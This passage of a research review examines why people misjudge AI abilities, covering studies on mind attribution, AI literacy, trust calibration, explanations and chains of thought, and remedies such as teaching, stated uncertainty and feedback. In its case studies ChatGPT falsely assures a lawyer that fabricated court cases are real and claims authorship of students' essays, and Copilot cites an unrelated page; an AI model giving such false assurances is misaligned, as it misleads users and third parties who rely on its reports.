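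In the last of the four studies, everyone saw the same robot do the same things, such as clearing a table. Some participants had to predict its next action and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They attributed more mind to the robot than the others did. This is the best evidence for the second and third premises, because only the need to predict differed between the groups. However, the paid group also rated the robot slightly higher on other qualities, and the researchers couldn't show that the increase was specific to mind.

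The need to predict something probably makes people more likely to see a mind in it, but the effect is modest. Most of the averages are close to the bottom of the scale. People mostly denied that the gadgets had minds, though a little less firmly when the gadgets were unpredictable.

The experiments provide much less evidence about opacity. In both conditions, participants didn't know how the gadgets worked, because the descriptions covered only what the gadgets did. The researchers varied how predictable the gadgets were, but not how much participants knew about the mechanism. When they asked the museum visitors how well they understood the robot's thought process, the answers didn't differ between the groups and were almost unrelated to how predictable the visitors found the robot.

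In the final study, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, and described two of them as if they were human and the other two objectively. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanized ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate. McCarthy and Dennett justify talk of beliefs by its success in prediction, and feeling able to predict something does not establish that success, because the illusion of explanatory depth shows that people overestimate how well they understand things.

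In the other result, people attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets than to the predictable ones but rated them less efficient (3.34 against 4.11). The lower rating makes sense, since people want a device like an alarm clock to behave predictably. People can therefore attribute more of a mind to a device while thinking it worse at its job.

### More magical but less capable

Most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. Most of the people asked to predict the result expected the opposite, including all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

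They first compared 27 countries, using a survey of attitudes and an index of AI skills based on things like job titles and online courses. Agreement with favourable statements about AI was, on average, about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the skills score of another. The gap shrank to under 4 points once they allowed for differences in income, education and life expectancy. They then gave individuals multiple-choice tests about AI. Among 234 American undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help with their essays. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored, on average, about one point lower on a seven-point scale of preference for AI over humans.

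In a study that looked for the reason, 1,000 people took a 17-question test and rated how magical AI seemed, how much awe they felt, how much they feared its effects on humanity, and how capable it was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. The table shows how the ratings, on seven-point scales, would typically differ for someone with five more right answers.

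| Rating | Difference for five more right answers |
|---|---|
| Seems magical | 0.65 lower |
| Inspires awe | 0.70 lower |
| Fear for humanity | 0.45 lower |
| Capable of the seven tasks | 0.35 higher |
| Willingness to adopt AI | 0.20 lower |

Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI saw it as more magical and were more willing to adopt it, even though they thought it less capable. These people's enthusiasm can't have come from overestimating what AI could do. When the researchers controlled for ratings of fear and capability, the link between knowing less and wanting AI more became stronger.

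The kind of task mattered too. In another study, some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others considered related tasks that don't, such as checking a newspaper's sources. People with lower scores were keener on AI for the first kind of task, and people with higher scores were keener on it for the second. Tully and colleagues explain this by comparing AI to a conjuring trick. A program that predicts which jokes people will find funny doesn't amaze someone who knows about pattern matching, but someone who doesn't know how it could do this may think that it has a sense of humour, and be amazed.

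This is evidence against the fourth premise in its general form. If seeing a system as magical led people to credit it with extra abilities, the people who found AI most magical should have rated it most capable. Low expectations may even help make AI seem magical, because a machine that writes a poem will astonish someone who thought machines couldn't.

However, the study doesn't show that people who know little about AI avoid over-attribution. Tully and colleagues didn't compare the capability ratings with what AI could do, so we can't tell which ratings were wrong. AI could already write news articles, for example, so some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. The seven tasks were also all outward performances. They didn't include abilities that people would infer if they thought of AI as being like a human, such as "understands what you tell it" or "notices when it is wrong".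 According to the conjuring-trick explanation, less knowledgeable people credit AI with human qualities, but the main studies measured how magical and awe-inspiring people found AI, not whether they believed it had those qualities.

Tully and colleagues also can't establish what causes what, because they measured people's knowledge but did not change it, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. The tests covered AI in general, so a high score doesn't mean that a person could explain any particular system. Engineers who build language models would presumably score very well, but the models are opaque to them too.

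A narrower version of the fourth premise fits both sets of results. Thinking of a system as a mind leads people to expect it to have intentions, understanding, humour and whatever else accompanies its visible abilities in humans, but not necessarily to think it is good at its job. A user could think a chatbot is rather unreliable and still assume it knows when it is guessing.

Neither group of researchers ran the experiment needed to show that opacity causes over-attribution. In that experiment, all participants would get the same system, but only half would be told how it works. They would all predict which tasks the system will get right, and the researchers would then run the tasks. If opacity causes the error, the participants given the explanation should predict fewer successes that don't occur, without predicting fewer of those that do.

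## Which abilities are wrongly attributed, and what corrects the error

To measure over-attribution, researchers have to compare what someone believes a system can do with how well it performs in tests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) expresses both as probabilities. If an AI's true probability of getting a task right is 0.65, a worker who puts it at 0.7 overestimates the AI, and one who puts it at 0.6 underestimates it.

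The comparison also needs a date, because a system can change while people's beliefs about it stay the same. Someone who expects a chatbot to answer 80% of questions correctly overestimates a model that gets 55% right and underestimates a successor that gets 95%. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed a public-health worker who had asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different communities, and it offered one about a bulletproof vest for Black and African American communities. When the worker repeated the request more recently, the model no longer did this.

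A study of reliance is only indirect evidence of what people believe, because a person in a hurry may accept an answer they doubt. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as something people do, such as accepting a wrong output, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. People may not even know how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used it to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody had said they would.

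### From one answer to the next

If people expect abilities to go together in machines as they do in humans, seeing a model answer one question correctly should raise their expectations of it on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how much people's expectations changed. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from arithmetic to law.

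For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change it, and used the model to estimate how people would generalize. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

Some of the participants' generalizations would have been safe with a human. After seeing a correct calculation of an economic quantity, they became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic. But Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly identified one player's position at the end of a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

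Such gaps can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user impressed by the second model gives it 100 questions of each of the three types and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the second user would have done better with the weaker model.

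Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. A person who would give a model probability b of answering a question correctly scores b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, and GPT-4 came first with 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

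Even the best of the eight models scored only 0.392, which makes that reversal less dramatic. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, and they would have doubted too few of them whichever model they used. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of people's expectations rather than reports from people who had used GPT-4, and all eight models are now old.

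### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People can also misjudge a single answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from each model's internal probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

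Given one right and one wrong answer, someone who guesses will rate the right one higher half the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while participants rated it higher only 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the participants' error came from overconfidence in the models' answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The overconfidence would probably be smaller with a model that was usually right.

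In a further experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the journal version, quotes Steyvers on the "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

A person who doesn't know an answer usually has trouble explaining it, so a good explanation is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model can also explain a wrong answer fluently. Readers who treat its explanation as they would a person's may be wrongly crediting it with the ability to show when it doesn't know the answer.

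A pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), found a similar gap among people solving problems with AI. On three of the problems, the share of users who believed their AI-assisted answer was correct exceeded the share of answers that were correct by 9.5, 12.8 and 21.5 percentage points.

### When people expect too little

People also commonly make the opposite error and trust a system too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. In 46 cases, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong, while in 13 they followed an incorrect one. These counts don't show that students were too sceptical overall, because the more often ChatGPT was right, the more chances students had to ignore good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*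 (2025), people who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34.

Opacity can itself make people cautious. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector or had studied those who did. Seven of them said that mistakes are hard to catch in systems that are more opaque than human decision-makers. One, talking about scores that predict reoffending, pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a score. The same person complained that others give AI an undeserved appearance of neutrality and objectivity. Being unable to see how a score was produced may lead the lawyer to distrust it and a less critical reader to consider it objective.

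### A herb and a hospital website

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied what people believe about an assistant built into software they already use. Twenty people recruited at King's College London thought aloud while using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the Edge browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. All had used other assistants but not Copilot.

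Most of these users took Copilot for a search engine that summarizes its results. This was nearly right, because Copilot searched with Microsoft's Bing and based its answers on what it found. But they mistakenly inferred from this that a cited page supported the claim next to it, and most felt no need to open the page.

One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link that seemed to come from a British hospital trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant found that "Sage and Thyme" was a mnemonic for talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the claims were correct, because they sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were.

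The participants also had incompatible theories about prompts. Some wrote as much detail as possible to get a detailed answer, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long prompts. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own wording. This habit can lead users to keep overestimating the system, since someone who blames every failure on the prompt has no reason to lower their opinion of it. With 20 participants, mostly young women at one university, the study shows that these beliefs exist but not how common they are. It is also limited to a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4.

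### Do more functions or visible reasoning make a system seem smarter?

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users saw a post with an AI panel beside it. The panel showed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

People who saw three functions correctly rated the assistant as more versatile. They didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent, and the explanation made no measurable difference to how intelligent it seemed. On average, participants rated the assistant's ability at 5.4 out of 7 but its resemblance to a person at 2.6, so they could consider it capable without seeing it as a person. The study didn't test whether these ratings were accurate.

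Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people take a displayed chain of thought as a sign of understanding because it resembles human deliberation, and then generalize from success at a narrow task to much broader competence. They want designers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They don't test their argument experimentally, and Mao's result counts slightly against it. But Mao's explanation was a brief panel that a quarter of the people shown it didn't report seeing, whereas a chain of thought can run to pages.

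### The lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine

In March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited court decisions that did not exist. Ibrahim and colleagues count six such cases. Steven Schwartz had got them from ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without checking them.

Schwartz told the court he had assumed ChatGPT was a "super search engine" and had never thought it could make up a case. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

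Schwartz wrongly believed that ChatGPT looked up existing documents. The version he used had no database of cases to search and produced citations one token at a time, like any other text. Three years later, Seymour's participants believed much the same about Copilot and were roughly right, but a system that does search can still misreport what it finds, as the thyme link shows.

Opacity explains this mistake fairly well, but only the opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill, Burrell's second reason. Schwartz needed to know only that there was no database, not what any neuron in the model did. Plenty of people could have told him that, and it would have given him a reason to check even the most convincing citation.

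Fluent language helps explain why he didn't discover the mistake sooner. The invented decisions had case names, docket numbers and legal reasoning in the usual style. If they had been clumsily written, he might have become suspicious even while he still believed he was using a search engine.

Marketing probably mattered less. Schwartz said he had heard about ChatGPT from his children and articles, which may explain why he tried it. But OpenAI's website warned that the chatbot could give incorrect information.

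### The instructor who asked ChatGPT about its own writing

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. Based on its answers, the instructor told students they would get no credit for the work, and the university withheld some diplomas while it investigated. The university later said nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the issue, and it cleared several students.

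The false belief in this case was that a chatbot can recognize its own writing. ChatGPT had no access to other people's conversations, and nobody had shown that it could reliably identify its own style. When a Reddit user asked it about an excerpt from the instructor's own dissertation, written before ChatGPT existed, the reply again suggested that AI had written the text.

Marketing is an even weaker explanation here. In January 2023 OpenAI released a separate program for detecting AI-written text, and admitted that it recognized only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, or about nine essays in a class of 100 students who had all written their own.

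The instructor's mistake came partly from not knowing how the model works, but a rough account might not have helped. Someone who had heard that a language model predicts the next word could reasonably guess that it would recognize its own text, because that text would consist of words to which the model assigns high probability. Some detectors use this idea. The instructor would have needed to know specifically that ChatGPT kept no record it could use, and to have some evidence of how well it could judge without one.

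The system's conversational form seems to explain more of the error, since nobody would ask a word processor whether it wrote something. People can usually tell whether they wrote a text, so it is natural to ask the same of anything that writes, and ChatGPT answered in plain English.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

An obvious remedy is to have the system explain each answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages the accuracy figures for right and wrong AI answers.

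| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones, so overall accuracy rose a little. Sources helped more because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

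Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, so they got no direct benefit from the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open one, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

Some explanations accidentally helped people spot wrong answers by contradicting themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

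*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared more kinds of explanation. Its 125 participants, split into five groups, were given hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
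|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Showing people arguments on both sides looks like the best option for catching errors. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

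More worryingly, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, but said this of the chain of thought in only 57%. A different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so the argument couldn't have described how the first model reached that answer. When participants found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed a mistake in a model's displayed reasoning trusted it about as much as people who saw reasoning without mistakes.

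The explanations in these experiments give reasons to believe an answer. They may teach the reader some physics or geography, but they provide no explanatory knowledge of the system, even apart from the evidence that a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful. A reader who spots a contradiction does gain some operational knowledge, namely that this answer is unreliable.

### Teaching people how systems work

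Lessons about how a system works can give people a real explanation of it, though only in outline. Weizenbaum expected such explanations to stop people from seeing the system as magical, and a single lesson might have prevented Schwartz's mistake. Survey evidence from Tully and colleagues is less encouraging, because people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers had supplied a prompt for each problem and left important information out of half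 the prompts.

Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, and their final scores were modestly higher.

These are good results for two hours of teaching, but the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The workshop also explained how models work and gave pupils practice in using them, so either part could have produced the improvement. Pupils' own ratings of how well they understood AI didn't reliably predict what they did.

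Other research suggests that practical advice improves people's performance more than an explanation of the mechanism does. Seymour and colleagues describe an experiment by Michelle Brachman and others on a system that people controlled in ordinary language. Some users got an explanation of how the system processed their requests, while others saw how earlier users had worded successful ones. The second group completed more tasks, but neither group came to understand the system much better. Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed the humanlike language people used about AI, but not how much they said they trusted it.

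Teaching users about a system seems most useful when they are wrong about what kind of system it is, such as when they mistake a chatbot for a search engine. Users can't learn from such teaching which of two well-written answers is wrong, and the developers don't know that from the mechanism either.

### Having the system say when it is unsure

A model can also state how likely it is to be right, which gives the user operational knowledge about a single answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

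Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer once they doubted the model's. Across those experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is still useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert, which the experiments didn't allow.

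According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers, but the effect depended on the wording.

The amount of doubt a model can usefully express is also limited, because its confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%. This requires withholding more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the user would get at most 37 right ones and about 2 wrong ones, and would lose at least 38 right ones.

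### Practice with feedback

Users can also learn how reliable a system is by using it and seeing when it is wrong. One person Yu and Talwalkar interviewed described asking AI for spreadsheet formulas. A wrong formula does no lasting harm, because it fails as soon as the user types it in. Someone who does this every week gets a good idea of the model's reliability without knowing how it works.

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained on roughly 70% of those occasions. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but people who ask a chatbot about history or medicine may never learn that it was wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines whether repeated use removes misperceptions, and cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice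 as confident. Use without feedback may therefore make misperceptions worse.

Feedback also has to be independent of the system. Many of Seymour's participants said they would check an important answer with a search engine, which they believed Copilot had also used. Such a check can expose an invented claim, but it may repeat a mistake already on the websites.

Even with good feedback, a user would have to check about 300 answers without finding a mistake to be confident that the error rate is below 1%. In Vafa's results, people react more strongly to errors than to successes, so a bad start could leave a user underestimating a system that is usually right.

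Researchers have not yet compared teaching people how a language model works with giving them the same amount of practice with feedback. Existing evidence suggests that practice is more likely to improve people's predictions, because it shows them the model's errors, but an explanation of the mechanism is more useful for questions nobody has thought to test.

The Texas instructor could have corrected the mistake by learning how ChatGPT works or, more easily, by testing it. Pasting in a few essays written before ChatGPT existed would have shown that its answers were worthless as evidence. But the instructor would first have had to doubt that a system that writes can recognize its own writing, and a short lesson on how chatbots work might have raised that doubt.
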